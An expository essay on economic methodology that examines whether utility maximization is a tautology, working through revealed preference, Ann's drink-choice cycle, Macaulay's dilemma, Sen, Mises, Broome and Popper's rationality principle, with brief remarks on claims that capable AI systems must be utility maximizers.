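# Is utility maximization a tautology? The debate in economic methodology and its bearing on claims about AI

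## What utility maximization says, and what would make it empty

Utility maximization is the assumption that people choose the option they rank highest among those open to them. Economists base their theories of household spending on it, and decision theorists use it to describe how a rational person ought to choose. Critics have long objected that the assumption is empty because, whatever a person does, an economist can say afterwards that she must have ranked it highest. If they are right, "people maximize utility" is true whatever people do, so it is a tautology and explains nothing. Defenders have given several answers, some of which are incompatible with each other. Some writers on artificial intelligence now claim that any sufficiently capable AI system must be a utility maximizer, and the same objection can be raised against that claim.

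Economists mean rather less by "maximizing utility" than the words suggest, and much of the dispute turns on how much less.

### A ranking and its numbers

Economists use the word "preference" more broadly than people do in everyday speech. The philosopher Daniel Hausman's chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Bonnie, who stays at home because she promised to babysit. In everyday speech, we could still say she prefers to go out with her friends. Economists would say that, given the promise, she prefers to stay at home. They count as part of a person's preferences whatever moves her to choose, apart from her beliefs and the limits on what she can do.

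A preference ordering is a ranking of options that is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, the person considers at least one to be at least as good as the other. If she considers each at least as good as the other, she is indifferent. It is transitive if it meets this condition: when A is at least as good as B, and B as C, A is at least as good as C. Real people's preferences can lack either property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) mentions someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct, so her ranking is incomplete. It also describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups may be indifferent at every step yet clearly prefer the first cup to the last, in which case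 her ranking is not transitive.

A utility function assigns a number to each option, so that one option gets at least as high a number as another exactly when the person ranks it at least as high. The function then represents the ordering. Suppose Ann ranks coffee above tea and tea above water. Here are three utility functions for her:

| | Numbering A | Numbering B | Numbering C |
|---|---|---|---|
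| Coffee | 3 | 100 | 10 |
| Tea | 2 | 60 | 7.7 |
| Water | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Numbering C consists of the square roots of numbering B, rounded. All three numberings put the drinks in the same order, as would any other numbering obtained by applying an order-preserving function *f*, which always turns a larger number into a larger number. If *u*(coffee) > *u*(tea), then *f*(*u*(coffee)) > *f*(*u*(tea)), and equal numbers stay equal. But the ratios between the numbers can change. Coffee has 1.5 times the utility of tea in numbering A and about 1.7 times in numbering B, so a remark like "Ann gets 1.5 times as much utility from coffee as from tea" reflects only somebody's choice of numbers.

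Hausman's chapter illustrates this with a person who writes the options on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and ties on the same row, then numbers the rows from the bottom up in any increasing way. Completeness ensures that every option has a row, and transitivity that none needs two. If Ann preferred coffee to tea, tea to water and water to coffee, the method would fail, because no numbers satisfy *u*(coffee) > *u*(tea) > *u*(water) > *u*(coffee). The lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* state that, for a finite set of options, a utility function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. With infinitely many options, economists usually add a condition called continuity, which excludes, for instance, a buyer who ranks cars by fuel efficiency and looks at acceleration only to break ties.

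Economists mostly used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure that people seek, until Vilfredo Pareto argued in the 1900s that nobody could measure such a quantity and that economists would have to use rankings instead. In the modern theory, coffee gets the higher utility number because Ann ranks it higher, so its utility is not her reason for choosing it. The theory also doesn't prescribe what she should want. In Hausman's example, if Peter prefers a side dish of mouse droppings to one of carrots, an economist can call him irrational only if he also prefers being healthy. Saying that Ann maximizes utility means that she ranks no available option above the one she takes.

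### Gambles

When outcomes are uncertain, economists work with expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose a faulty machine gives Ann coffee with probability 0.7 and water with probability 0.3, while the kettle gives tea for certain. In numbering B the machine has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70, against 60 for tea, so an expected-utility maximizer with those numbers uses the machine. In numbering C the machine has an expected utility of 7, against 7.7 for tea, so she boils the kettle. Both numberings rank the drinks in the same order but lead to different choices about the gamble, so the numbers now carry information beyond order. Tea gets 60 in numbering B because Ann would be indifferent between tea for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of coffee and a 40% chance of water. Only changes of the form *aU*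 + *b*, with *a* positive, preserve all such comparisons, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. This richer scale requires a further condition on preferences, called independence: if two gambles differ in just one prize, Ann must prefer the gamble with the prize she prefers.

### A process in the head, or a pattern in the choices

"Ann maximizes utility" can describe a mental process in which Ann surveys the drinks, compares them and takes the one she ranks highest. A psychologist who could follow her thoughts might find that description false. The sentence can also describe her choices alone. On this as-if reading, it means that there is some preference ordering under which everything she chose was a best available option. Economists say that such an ordering rationalizes her choices, but the term doesn't imply that the choices were sensible or that she reasoned about them.

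The phrase "as if" became common in economics largely because of a 1953 essay by Milton Friedman, reprinted in Hausman's *The Philosophy of Economics* (2007). Friedman considered the hypothesis that the leaves on a tree are positioned as if each sought as much sunlight as it could get, given the position of its neighbours. Leaves don't seek anything, but the hypothesis correctly implies that in the northern hemisphere they grow denser on the south side of a tree, and less so where something shades that side. Similarly, an expert billiard player makes his shots as if he knew the relevant formulas, though he may say that he "just figures it out". Friedman wanted economists to judge the hypothesis that firms maximize expected returns by its predictions, whatever managers say about how they set prices.

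An observer can describe sunlight and returns without first looking at what the leaves or the firm did, and so can discover that a leaf is badly placed. Ann's case is different because utility, in the modern sense, is only a place in her ranking. An observer who learns about that ranking solely from her choices has nothing separate to check those choices against.

Economists disagree about how far to take the as-if reading. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer wrote in 2008 that in the standard approach "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonyms. Hausman's chapter defends the opposing view, that preferences are states of mind which, together with beliefs, cause choices. His best example is Romeo, who finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison, not knowing that he could still elope with her. If choices define preferences, Romeo preferred death to eloping with Juliet, which is absurd.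 The example shows that an observer cannot infer a person's preference ranking from behaviour without assuming something about what the person believed. It does not show that choosing involves deliberation, since Romeo need not have calculated anything.

The charge that utility maximization is empty is strongest against the as-if reading. If the theory is instead read as a claim about what goes on in Ann's head, it could clearly be wrong.

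### Choices that fit no ordering

Revealed preference, an approach Paul Samuelson began in 1938 to rid consumer theory of mental states, lets us ask whether a claim about the pattern of her choices could also be wrong. It infers or tests preferences from choices alone. Its basic condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP): if a person chooses *x* from a menu that also contains *y*, she never chooses only *y* from a menu that contains both. A related condition, GARP, applies to data on purchases at changing prices.

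Ann chooses coffee when offered coffee and tea, but tea when offered coffee, tea and water. If coffee was the only drink she would have accepted from the first menu, and tea the only one from the second, she has violated the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP). No preference ordering fits both choices, because the first requires coffee to rank above tea and the second requires the reverse. But if Ann were indifferent between coffee and tea, she might take either on a given day, so an observer who saw her choose each once could not tell whether she was indifferent or inconsistent.

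Satisfying WARP is equivalent to choosing as if by an ordering, provided the observer has the person's choices from every menu of two or three options. Choices that come from an ordering, where the person would accept exactly the top-ranked items on each menu, always satisfy WARP. Conversely, if her choices satisfy WARP and the observer has those from all the two- and three-option menus, he can construct a complete and transitive ranking whose top items on each menu are exactly what she chooses.

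People sometimes violate the condition for sensible reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a visitor who is offered tea at a friend's house and stays for a cup rather than go home. On the next visit, the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, and the visitor leaves. The visitor chose tea over going home when those were the only options, but chose going home once cocaine was added. One may feel that "tea with a friend" and "tea with a friend who has cocaine on the table" are different options. Whether economists are entitled to distinguish options this way, and how often, matters a great deal to the charge that utility maximization is empty.

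### Tautologies, testable claims and claims that are neither

A tautology is a statement that is true by its logical form or by definitions alone. "It is raining or it is not raining" is true in any weather because of the words "or" and "not", and "triangles have three angles" is true because of what "triangle" means. Philosophers disagree about what makes a truth logical, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Truth* notes that they agree a logical truth could not be false. Believing a tautology therefore carries no risk of error, but nobody can use one to predict the weather.

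The same sentence can be a definition or an empirical claim. Karl Popper (1959) pointed out in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that one can read the axioms of geometry in either way. If "straight line" means whatever satisfies the axioms, they are conventions and no measurement can count against them. If it means the path of a light ray, they are a hypothesis about light, which may be false. Someone who says that people maximize utility may likewise be defining a word or making a claim about people, and may switch between the two without noticing.

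A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, so even a true claim that nobody doubts can be falsifiable. Popper took falsifiability as the mark of empirical science, and his argument rests on a difference between universal statements ("all swans are white") and existential ones ("there is a black swan"). Suppose both statements cover every place and time. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, because there are always more swans to inspect, but one black swan refutes it. That same bird proves that there is a black swan, a statement no failed search can refute, since a black swan may be somewhere nobody has looked. Denying a universal statement amounts to asserting an existential one, and vice versa. For example, "not all swans are white" amounts to "there is a swan that is not white".

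This depends on the domain being unlimited. Someone could prove or disprove "All the swans on this pond are white" by checking each swan on the pond.

No observation can refute an unlimited existential statement taken by itself, so Popper called such statements "metaphysical", by which he meant non-empirical, not nonsensical. A statement of this kind can become empirical when it is combined with other statements. Chemists searched in vain for element 72 when they had little more to go on than the idea that it existed. They found it, and named it hafnium, after Niels Bohr's theory had predicted several of its properties, because they then knew what to look for.

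In the debate about maximization, "metaphysical" usually refers more narrowly to a statement that could be false but that observation can neither prove nor refute. The stock example is "for every metal there is a melting point", which Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, takes from the philosopher John Watkins. Nobody can test every metal, and a metal that has not melted so far might melt at a higher temperature. Yet the statement is not a tautology, because the meaning of "metal" does not rule out a metal that never melts.

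Refuting a claim is harder in practice than in logic. A reported black swan may be a misidentified goose. Popper recognized this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he thought scientists must at some point simply agree to accept an observation before it can refute anything. Tests also depend on assumptions beyond the claim being tested. Hausman notes that an economist who uses laboratory choices to test a theory of choice has to assume something about which factors influence the subjects' preferences. If the prediction fails, that assumption may be wrong rather than the theory.

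The maximization hypothesis is the claim that every decision-maker chooses what is best by some preference ordering. *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis* (Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik, 1999) examines it in roughly this form. The phrase "every decision-maker" suggests that a single violation of the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) would refute the hypothesis, as a single black swan refutes "all swans are white". But "some preference ordering" makes it resemble "there is a black swan", which a failed search cannot refute if there is always more to search, and the supply of possible orderings may be endless. And if economists count whatever moved Bonnie to stay at home as a preference, the hypothesis begins to look like a definition. It could therefore be a claim that evidence could overturn, a statement that might be false without anyone ever being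 able to show it, or a tautology.

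## The charge of circularity, and how a utility function can be fitted to any behaviour

Critics have usually argued that the hypothesis is a tautology, and did so well before economists had utility functions. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen traces the complaint to the 1720s, when Joseph Butler preached at the Rolls Chapel in London against defining a person's interests so widely that everything she does must serve them.

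### Macaulay's dilemma

Thomas Babington Macaulay put the complaint more fully in the *Edinburgh Review* in 1829. He was criticizing an essay in which James Mill, a follower of Jeremy Bentham, tried to deduce a theory of government from human nature. Mill reasoned that people take what they want when they can. Since kings and aristocrats can, he concluded that they will plunder their subjects unless somebody checks them, and that the only dependable check is a body of representatives who face frequent elections.

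Macaulay granted that men always act from self-interest but said he learned nothing from this, because it meant only that "men, if they can, will do as they choose". One man goes without his dinner to add a shilling to a hundred thousand pounds, while another runs into debt to host balls. One cuts his father's throat to get his old clothes, and another risks his life to save an enemy. All four act from self-interest in this sense. We can infer what a man thought his interest was from what he did, but we cannot use his interest to predict what he will do. Macaulay compared the principle to "whatever is, is", which adds nothing to an argument about rain.

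Macaulay also argued that Mill's defenders could not rescue the claim by narrowing "self-interest" to something such as wealth and power. If the term leaves out any motive that moves people, the claim is no longer a truism, but it is false. He accused Mill of using both senses, winning readers' agreement with the wide one, which nobody could deny, and then reasoning as if people desired only what they could get by plunder and oppression. Mill himself had remarked in his essay that the Danes lived under an absolute king and were as well governed as any people in Europe, which is evidence against the narrow claim.

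John Stuart Mill thought that his father, James Mill, had answered Macaulay badly. Liberty Matters' *Two James Mill Myths, Part II* (2014) quotes a passage from the son's *Autobiography* in which he complained that his father treated Macaulay's argument as an attack on reason. He thought his father should have replied that he was writing an article for parliamentary reform, not a scientific treatise. With that reply, James Mill could have defended the article as a case for reform based on a rough rule about greedy rulers, but he could no longer have claimed to deduce democracy from human nature.

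### How economists came to share the problem

Once "utility" meant only a place in a person's ranking rather than a quantity of pleasure, economists were open to Macaulay's objection. Two economists raised versions of it in 1938. Terence Hutchison, in *The Significance and Basic Postulates of Economic Theory*, brought Popper's test of falsifiability into economics and argued that the propositions of pure theory had no empirical content, since no conceivable fact could contradict them. Samuelson, in the article that began revealed preference theory, questioned the assumption that the more tea a person already has, the less coffee she will give up for another cup. He asked why anyone should believe this, except that it led to plausible conclusions about what people buy. But economists were trying to explain what people buy, so he concluded that the argument was either circular or, to many people,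 inadmissible.

In *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), Samuelson admitted, in words that Sen quotes, that economists explained behaviour by preferences "which are in turn defined only by behavior". Yet he held that utility theory was "not in a technical sense meaningless". It requires a person's choices to be consistent with one another, and an observer might find that they are not.

In *Economic Philosophy* (1962), Joan Robinson accused the concept of utility of "impregnable circularity", because utility is the quality in goods that makes people want to buy them, and the fact that people want to buy them shows that the goods have utility. This criticism is fair against anyone who offers utility as the reason for a purchase. It does not refute Samuelson's defence, because her argument considers only a single purchase of one good, and a single purchase cannot be inconsistent with anything.

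Sen's criticism allows for the requirement that choices be consistent. If economists define a person's interests by whatever she chooses, then as long as she is consistent, she will appear to maximize her own utility, whether she is an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. Sen called this "definitional egoism" and contrasted it with the older, substantive kind. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth made it the first principle of economics that self-interest alone moves every agent. He thought this was untrue of most people, whom he considered impure egoists, but close enough to the truth in war and trade. The economists Sen was criticizing had moved from Edgeworth's narrow sense of self-interest to the wide sense in Macaulay's dilemma.

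### Mises and the principle that needs no evidence

Ludwig von Mises, the Austrian economist, accepted a good part of the charge but did not think it exposed a fault. He built economics on the axiom that people act, meaning that they use means to reach ends they desire. According to Mises Daily, he considered this a law of thought, true prior to all experience, a view in the spirit of Immanuel Kant. If he was right, someone who complains that no observation could refute the axiom has misunderstood what kind of statement it is. In *Human Action* (1949), Mises compared economics to geometry, where Pythagoras's theorem is already contained in the axioms but people still learn something when they derive it.

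Murray Rothbard, an American follower of Ludwig von Mises, answered the charge of circularity in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956). The economist Irving Fisher had written that each man acts as he desires. Alan Sweezy objected that this was circular, since we discover the desires only through the actions. Rothbard replied that the concept of human action implies that desires exist, because human actions have motives, unlike the movements of the bodies that physicists study. An economist can therefore be certain that some desire lay behind an action, and needs to observe the action only to learn which desire it was. Rothbard differed from Mises on the source of this certainty. He called the axiom of human action a law of reality that people know from inner experience, though he agreed that nobody could conceivably falsify it.

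This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that "desire" is only another name for behaviour. Ann knows that she wanted the coffee without having to watch herself drink it. The axiom also distinguishes her from a falling stone. But we cannot use it to predict whether she will take coffee or tea, because Rothbard still infers her particular desires from her actions, which is the only direction of inference that Macaulay had allowed.

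The comparison with geometry has a similar limit. A builder can rely on Pythagoras's theorem because he has a separate way of checking that his walls are straight. An economist applying the axiom to next week's coffee sales needs separate information about what people want, which the axiom does not supply.

### Circular, irrefutable, or fitted afterwards

People who call utility maximization empty may be making any of three complaints, and answering one often doesn't answer the others.

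One complaint is that economists define utility by choice, which is a problem when they use utility to explain choice. If "coffee had more utility for Ann" means that she chose coffee, it cannot also be why she chose it. Sen thought the definition rested on the mistaken idea that we can learn what people really prefer only by watching what they choose. We can also ask them, and a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare is only one. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* answers the complaint by treating preferences as states of mind. But even an economist who keeps the definition can claim that all of Ann's choices fit one ordering, and that claim could be false.

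A different complaint is that no observation could refute the hypothesis. Redefining utility does not settle this, because even if preferences are real states of mind, an observer who cannot see them may never be able to show that a person chose against all the preferences she had. Sidney Winter wrote in 1964 that "any behavior can in one way or another be rationalized as maximizing behavior". Geoffrey Hodgson (2003), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, quotes him with approval and applies the point to what looks like the theory's firmest prediction, that a buyer will buy less of a good if its price rises and she receives enough money to make up for the rise. Hodgson objects that nobody can measure utility, so nobody knows how much money would be enough. If she buys more, an economist can always say that the compensation was wrong.

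He overstates the difficulty here. Without measuring utility, an observer can give the buyer just enough money to afford her old basket at the new prices. If she spends it all and buys more of the good whose price rose, she must have been able to afford her new basket at the old prices, when she chose the old one. Leaving ties aside, that violates WARP. The constructions below show how an economist might still explain the violation away.

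The remaining complaint is that economists choose the utility function after the fact. This is a complaint about how researchers behave, and it can be justified even when every claim they make is refutable. Hodgson gives the example of voting. Early models implied that nobody would vote in a large election, because one vote is so unlikely to change the result that the trouble of casting it outweighs any benefit. Millions of people do vote, which refuted the models. Political theorists then supposed that people get utility from the act of voting, and their models came closer to actual turnout. This looks suspicious because they picked the new function to fit the figures that had refuted the old one. They could remove the suspicion by testing the new function on something else. For instance, people who vote purely for the satisfaction of voting should hardly care whether the race is close.

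Economists may disagree about the theory partly because they treat these complaints as one. Sen guessed that a poll of his fellow economists would find some who thought the theory unfalsifiable, some who thought it falsifiable but not yet falsified, and some who thought it falsifiable and plainly false.

### One cycle, and four ways to explain it away

Suppose Ann's office puts out two drinks each day. On Monday she takes coffee over tea, on Tuesday tea over water, and on Wednesday water over coffee. No strict ranking (one without ties) fits these choices, because one drink would have to come top and she has turned down each of them once.

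With two drinks to choose from on each of three days, Ann could produce 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different records. Three drinks have six strict rankings, and each ranking yields a different record. The claim that she has a strict ranking therefore excludes the other two records, which are her cycle and the same cycle in reverse. That isn't much, but it is enough to stop the claim being a tautology.

Ann's three choices do not violate WARP by themselves, because WARP compares menus that have two options in common, and no two of these menus do. But suppose that on each day she would have accepted only the drink she took. If the office then offers all three drinks together, she will violate WARP whichever one she takes. If she takes coffee, for example, she chooses it with water available, although on Wednesday, when she was offered only those two, she would have accepted only water.

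A defender of maximization who wants to keep Ann has several ways to do it.

**A constant utility.** He can give every drink the same number, say 5. Nothing on offer was ever better than what Ann took, so each choice was a best one, and the function rationalizes her record. If utility depends only on the drink, this is the only kind of function that will work. Her choices require

*u*(coffee) ≥ *u*(tea) ≥ *u*(water) ≥ *u*(coffee),

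and three numbers can satisfy that only if they are all equal.

Ann may really be indifferent between the drinks. But the same function would have fitted any other record, including one produced by tossing a coin, and it doesn't help predict what she will take on Thursday. Dasgupta and colleagues exclude this construction by definition. In their version of the hypothesis, the ordering must rank what a person chose above every other option on the menu. An observer could also look for evidence against indifference, such as Ann walking up two flights of stairs to get coffee when there was tea on her desk. Someone defending the claim that she is indifferent between the drinks could reply that she is also indifferent to climbing stairs.

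The defender can instead assign 1 to what Ann did and 0 to everything else. If he applies this rule to drinks, the function is constant again, because Ann took each drink once and so each gets a 1. He has to apply it to something more detailed, such as the whole three-day record. The record that occurred then gets a 1 and the other seven get a 0. This makes Ann's behaviour the single best of the eight possibilities, so requiring a unique best option does not rule out this construction.

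The rule works equally well for a stone rolling downhill, if we count every path it did not take as an alternative, so Ann need not be a person or choose anything. Hodgson regards this generality as a weakness, because a theory that fits every organism has to leave out whatever is peculiar to human beings. Some writers use the same construction in arguments about AI, letting utility depend on the whole history of a system's behaviour.

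The defender cannot write the function down until Wednesday evening, which makes this the most extreme form of choosing the function after the fact. Adding Thursday makes sixteen possible records, and he has to wait until Thursday evening to know which of them to assign the value 1.

The defender can say that Ann's tastes changed, and that she ranked coffee above tea and tea above water on Monday and Tuesday but ranked water first by Wednesday. One change is enough, because a single strict ranking fits any two of her three choices. This explanation may well be true, since people do stop liking coffee.

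Sen saw that consistency is hard to test outside a laboratory. If someone picks one option over another and soon does the opposite, a revealed-preference theorist has to conclude either that the person is inconsistent or that their preferences are changing. The longer the gap between the choices, the harder it is to tell which. Looking at each choice separately also misrepresents people who like variety. If Ann wants a different drink each day, she is ranking weeks of drinks rather than individual drinks.

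Bruce Caldwell argued in 1983 that consistency tests cannot refute maximization, because they always also test the assumption that the person's preferences and information have stayed the same. Dasgupta and colleagues reply that this depends on how one states the hypothesis. They attribute to each person a single ordering that covers all her choices, so if her preferences change in a way that produces a violation, the hypothesis is false of her. Someone who says only that a person has some ordering at each moment makes a much weaker claim, since a new ordering every day would fit any behaviour. George Stigler and Gary Becker had already proposed in 1977 to rule out any appeal to changed tastes.

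**A finer description of the options.** Finally, the defender can deny that Ann ever faced the same option twice. Coffee when the alternative is tea, he says, is one thing, and coffee when the alternative is water is another. Labelling each drink with its menu turns three options into six, and a strict ranking of the six is easy to find:

| Menu | What Ann took | Utility | What she refused | Utility |
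|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee or tea | Coffee, with tea available | 6 | Tea, with coffee available | 3 |
| Tea or water | Tea, with water available | 5 | Water, with tea available | 2 |
| Water or coffee | Water, with coffee available | 4 | Coffee, with water available | 1 |

On each row the option she took has the higher number, so the cycle is gone. But the defender could have fitted numbers to any other record in the same way. If Ann had taken tea on Monday, the defender would have swapped the 6 and the 3. Before the relabelling, the claim that she has a strict ranking excluded two of the eight possible records. Now it excludes none, because two choices can conflict only if they concern some of the same options, and no option now appears on more than one menu.

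The new ranking also contains comparisons that no choice could test. According to the table, Ann ranks coffee when tea is available above coffee when water is available. Nobody can put those two options on one menu, because each label includes the menu it comes from.

Labelling dishes by the menu they appear on does not help if the menu stays the same. Dasgupta and colleagues describe a diner who chooses beef stew over rice salad on some days and does the reverse on others. An observer who knows nothing else cannot find a fixed rule for his choices, let alone an ordering. But the diner eats hot meat dishes in cold weather and light salads in hot weather. If the observer labels the dishes by the weather, the diner's choices fit an ordering. This finer description seems to be correct, and anyone who insisted that the diner was inconsistent would be missing the obvious effect of the weather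 on what he wants to eat.

### The guest and the last apple

Sen used a case like this to argue that consistency does not make sense without some idea of what the person is trying to do. In a version from Dasgupta and colleagues, a party guest takes an apple whenever the tray holds several each of apples, oranges and pears, but takes an orange when it holds one apple and several oranges. If the options are described simply as "apple", "orange" and "pear", he has violated WARP, because he took an apple when oranges were available and then took an orange when an apple was available.

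The guest avoids the last apple because taking it would be rude. So "take one of several apples" and "take the only apple, and seem rude" are different options. When they are ranked separately, the guest's choices fit a simple order: one of several apples first, then an orange, then the last apple.

Formally, this is the same relabelling that made Ann's choices consistent, but it removes much less of the theory's testable content. The observer split the apple into two options and left the orange as one, so "take an orange" is still on both trays and the two choices still constrain each other. The reason for the split also yields predictions about other situations. If the guest is being polite, he should take the apple when the host puts a second one on the tray, and probably also when he is at home alone with one apple and a bowl of oranges. He might do neither, which would count against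 the explanation. Ann's labels imply nothing about menus she has not yet faced.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed a general rule for telling the two cases apart. Under his rule, we count two outcomes as separate if some difference between them would justify a preference, and as a single outcome if no difference would.

Broome's own example has the same shape as Ann's cycle, but his character has reasons. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering in the Alps, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone to the mountains. Maurice can say that there are two ways of staying at home, one cowardly and one not. If we accept this, he has four outcomes and a perfectly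 good ranking of them:

1. Staying at home, having turned down Rome
2. Visiting Rome
3. Going mountaineering
4. Staying at home, having turned down the mountains

By Broome's rule, Maurice may count staying home as two different outcomes only if it is rational for him to care whether he has turned down a mountaineering trip. If so, his preferences are consistent; otherwise, staying home is a single outcome and his preferences are cyclic. Ann, as described so far, fails the test because nobody has given a reason why she should care which other drink was available. She would pass if, say, the coffee machine had smelled of burning on Wednesday.

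Applying the rule requires a judgement about which differences are worth caring about, as Broome intended. He was arguing against followers of David Hume who hold that no preference is irrational in itself and that preferences need only be consistent with one another to be rational. If it can be rational to care about any difference, people like Maurice can always divide their outcomes until the inconsistency disappears, so requiring consistency rules nothing out. Broome concluded that these philosophers had to accept some rational limits on preference or stop requiring consistency. Many economists would find either option unwelcome. They usually don't judge what people want, as in the case of Peter and his side dish of mouse droppings.

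Broome's rule is also better suited to assessing whether a person is rational than to predicting what she will do. A superstitious buyer might refuse any house numbered 13. Perhaps it isn't rational to care about the number, in which case Broome's rule treats that house and an otherwise identical one with a different number as the same outcome. But an estate agent who wants to predict which house she will buy has to treat them as different outcomes.

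The way a person divides up the options is what matters for prediction, and Dasgupta and colleagues take that as the true description. They argue that an outside observer can never be sure of having found it, because every option has endless features and he does not know which of them the person cares about. So when he sees an apparent violation of WARP, he may have described the options correctly, in which case the person is inconsistent. He may have described them wrongly, and a better description would show her to be consistent. Or he may have described them wrongly while she is inconsistent anyway. He cannot settle the matter by trying each description in turn, because there is always another. To rule them all out, he would have to control every conceivable feature of the situation and know that he had done so.

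That argument shows that no choice can conclusively refute the claim that some description would make a person consistent, but it does not show that all descriptions are equally good. A host who wonders whether his guest is avoiding the last apple can put out a second one, or mention that there are more in the kitchen, and see whether the guest takes one. This will not prove it, because the guest may have some other reason for declining. But "the last apple" describes any tray with one apple left, so the host can go on testing the description at other parties. Each of Ann's six labels applies to only one menu, and even offering her that menu again would not test the label, since the defender could add the date to it.

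## Popper's rationality principle, nearly empty and yet kept

Popper told social scientists to assume that people act appropriately to their situation, and to keep assuming it even when their theories failed. He called this assumption the rationality principle, and admitted that it was almost empty and also false. His position is surprising because he made falsifiability the mark of empirical science, a standard that seems to favor the critics of utility maximization. His main account of the principle is "Models, Instruments, and Truth", a 1963 Harvard lecture. An extract, *The Rationality Principle* (1967), appeared in French and later in English, but the full text came out only in 1994.

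In his autobiography, Popper described his method as an attempt to extend the method of marginal utility theory to the other social sciences (quoted in Palacio-Vera and Ayala, *Popper's 'Rationality Principle' reconsidered*, 2016). So if he had good grounds for keeping an almost empty principle, economists may have the same grounds for keeping the maximization hypothesis.

### How Richard crosses the road

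Popper began with the example of explaining why lunar eclipses keep happening, and only when the moon is full. A rough model can use a lamp for the sun, a wooden ball circling it for the earth, and a smaller ball circling the earth for the moon. The smaller ball's path is tilted, so it passes through the earth's shadow at some full moons but not at others. This model shows how the bodies are arranged but not why they move. For that we need Newton's laws, which, in Popper's word, "animate" the model.

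Popper thought that social scientists, too, mostly explain kinds of event, such as the seasonal rise in unemployment among building workers, and so need models of typical situations. He called the method of building these models situational analysis. In his example, which Miller retells in *The Rationality Principle Idealized* (2012), we want to explain the path a man called Richard takes across a road, with its stops and swerves.

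| Element | In Richard's case | What we could not explain without it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical obstacles | Moving and parked cars | Why he stops halfway, or walks round something |
| Social institutions | The rules of the road, signs, a police officer | Why he waits at an empty road |
| Aim | To get across safely | Why he steps off the pavement at all, and why he avoids the cars |
| Knowledge | What he knows about the cars and the rules | Why a sign he has seen affects him and one he has missed does not |
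| Rationality principle | He acts appropriately to all of this | Why any movement follows from the description |

In Popper's example of Richard crossing a road, the rationality principle stays the same for every crossing, and only the description of the situation changes. If Richard is late for a train, we change the aim in the description, and if the town has no traffic lights, we change the rules. Some predictions even follow from the constraints alone, however people choose within them.

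The description leaves out most of what is in Richard's head. He may be humming Verdi or thinking about a Sanskrit text, but neither affects his path. Popper went further and left out people's own accounts of their motives. When the reasons businesspeople gave in questionnaires for their prices did not match the theory of profit maximization, he replied that such evidence was not necessarily relevant. This resembles Friedman's argument about managers and billiard players, except that Popper thought a good situational model was approximately true.

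Notturno (2013), who edited the 1994 volume, argues in *Truth, Rationality, and the Situation* that maximizing utility under a budget is an aim, so it belongs to the situation, just as Richard's wish to cross the road does. He warns that economists who build such an aim into the rationality principle exempt it from examination. He is right if "utility" means something definite, such as money or pleasure. But in the modern sense, maximizing utility means only doing what one ranks highest, which is hard to distinguish from the principle itself.

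### Why Popper kept a principle he thought false

Nobody can predict anything from the principle alone. But if Ann wants to stay awake, believes coffee is the strongest drink on the table, and acts appropriately, she will take coffee. The interesting claims here are about what she wants and believes. Popper advised social scientists to put their whole theory into the account of the situation, and called what remained "a kind of zero principle".

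Popper thought the principle false because of people like the flustered driver, who keeps trying to park where there is no space, and because some people judge their situation less well than others do. Since the principle covers everyone, a single exception makes it false. This was his reply to those who, like Mises, thought such a principle true prior to all experience, and also to the charge of tautology, since a tautology can't be false. (Lawrence Boland later defended maximization differently, arguing that it might be false but that nobody could show that it was.) Popper's reply depends on the driver being a genuine exception, which is harder to establish than he supposed.

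His advice to keep the principle is easiest to follow with the steps of an explanation written out. The philosopher Noretta Koertge did this in a scheme that Ostapiuk quotes in *Neoclassical Economics' Immunisation Strategies Against Behavioural Economics* (2024). Applied to Richard, it runs:

1. Richard was in a situation of type C.
2. In a situation of type C, the appropriate thing to do is *x*.
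3. People always act appropriately to their situation.
4. Therefore Richard did *x*.

If Richard did something else, at least one of the first three statements is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone. Popper's policy was to reject the account of the situation and always keep the principle.

Suppose our model implies that Richard will wait at a red light, but he walks straight out. If we conclude that he acted inappropriately, we may be right, but we learn only that the rationality principle has exceptions, which we already knew. If we reexamine his situation instead, we may find that he was in a hurry and didn't notice the light. We then learn something about Richard, and perhaps about the placement of the traffic lights. We can also test this explanation by seeing whether he stops when somebody points out the light. This was Popper's main argument, and it is a good one for cases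 like Richard's.

Popper gave three further reasons, which are weaker. One is that the principle is close enough to the truth that, when a theory fails badly, the model is probably at fault. Lagueux (1993), in *Popper and the Rationality Principle*, replies that this holds only across many cases. In the case of the flustered driver, our model of the street, the car and what he wants may be entirely correct. The principle would then be at fault, and blaming the model would lead us to change a true description.

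Popper also feared that without the principle, model-building would become arbitrary, because a researcher could explain each new action by a new whim. But other principles are available, such as Herbert Simon's proposal that people "satisfice", meaning they settle for an option that is good enough without looking for the best. A researcher who specifies in advance what counts as good enough can use this principle to make predictions that could turn out to be false. A follower of Popper might reply that settling for good enough is appropriate when searching takes effort, but expanding the rationality principle to include satisficing would make it even emptier.

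Finally, Popper observed that competing theories usually share the principle, so a test that favours one of them gives no reason to reject the principle. This is true as long as nobody proposes a competitor that lacks it. Miller points out that most theories employ the principle today but may not always do so, and that a theory without it may turn out to be nearer the truth.

### The situation as it is, and as the person sees it

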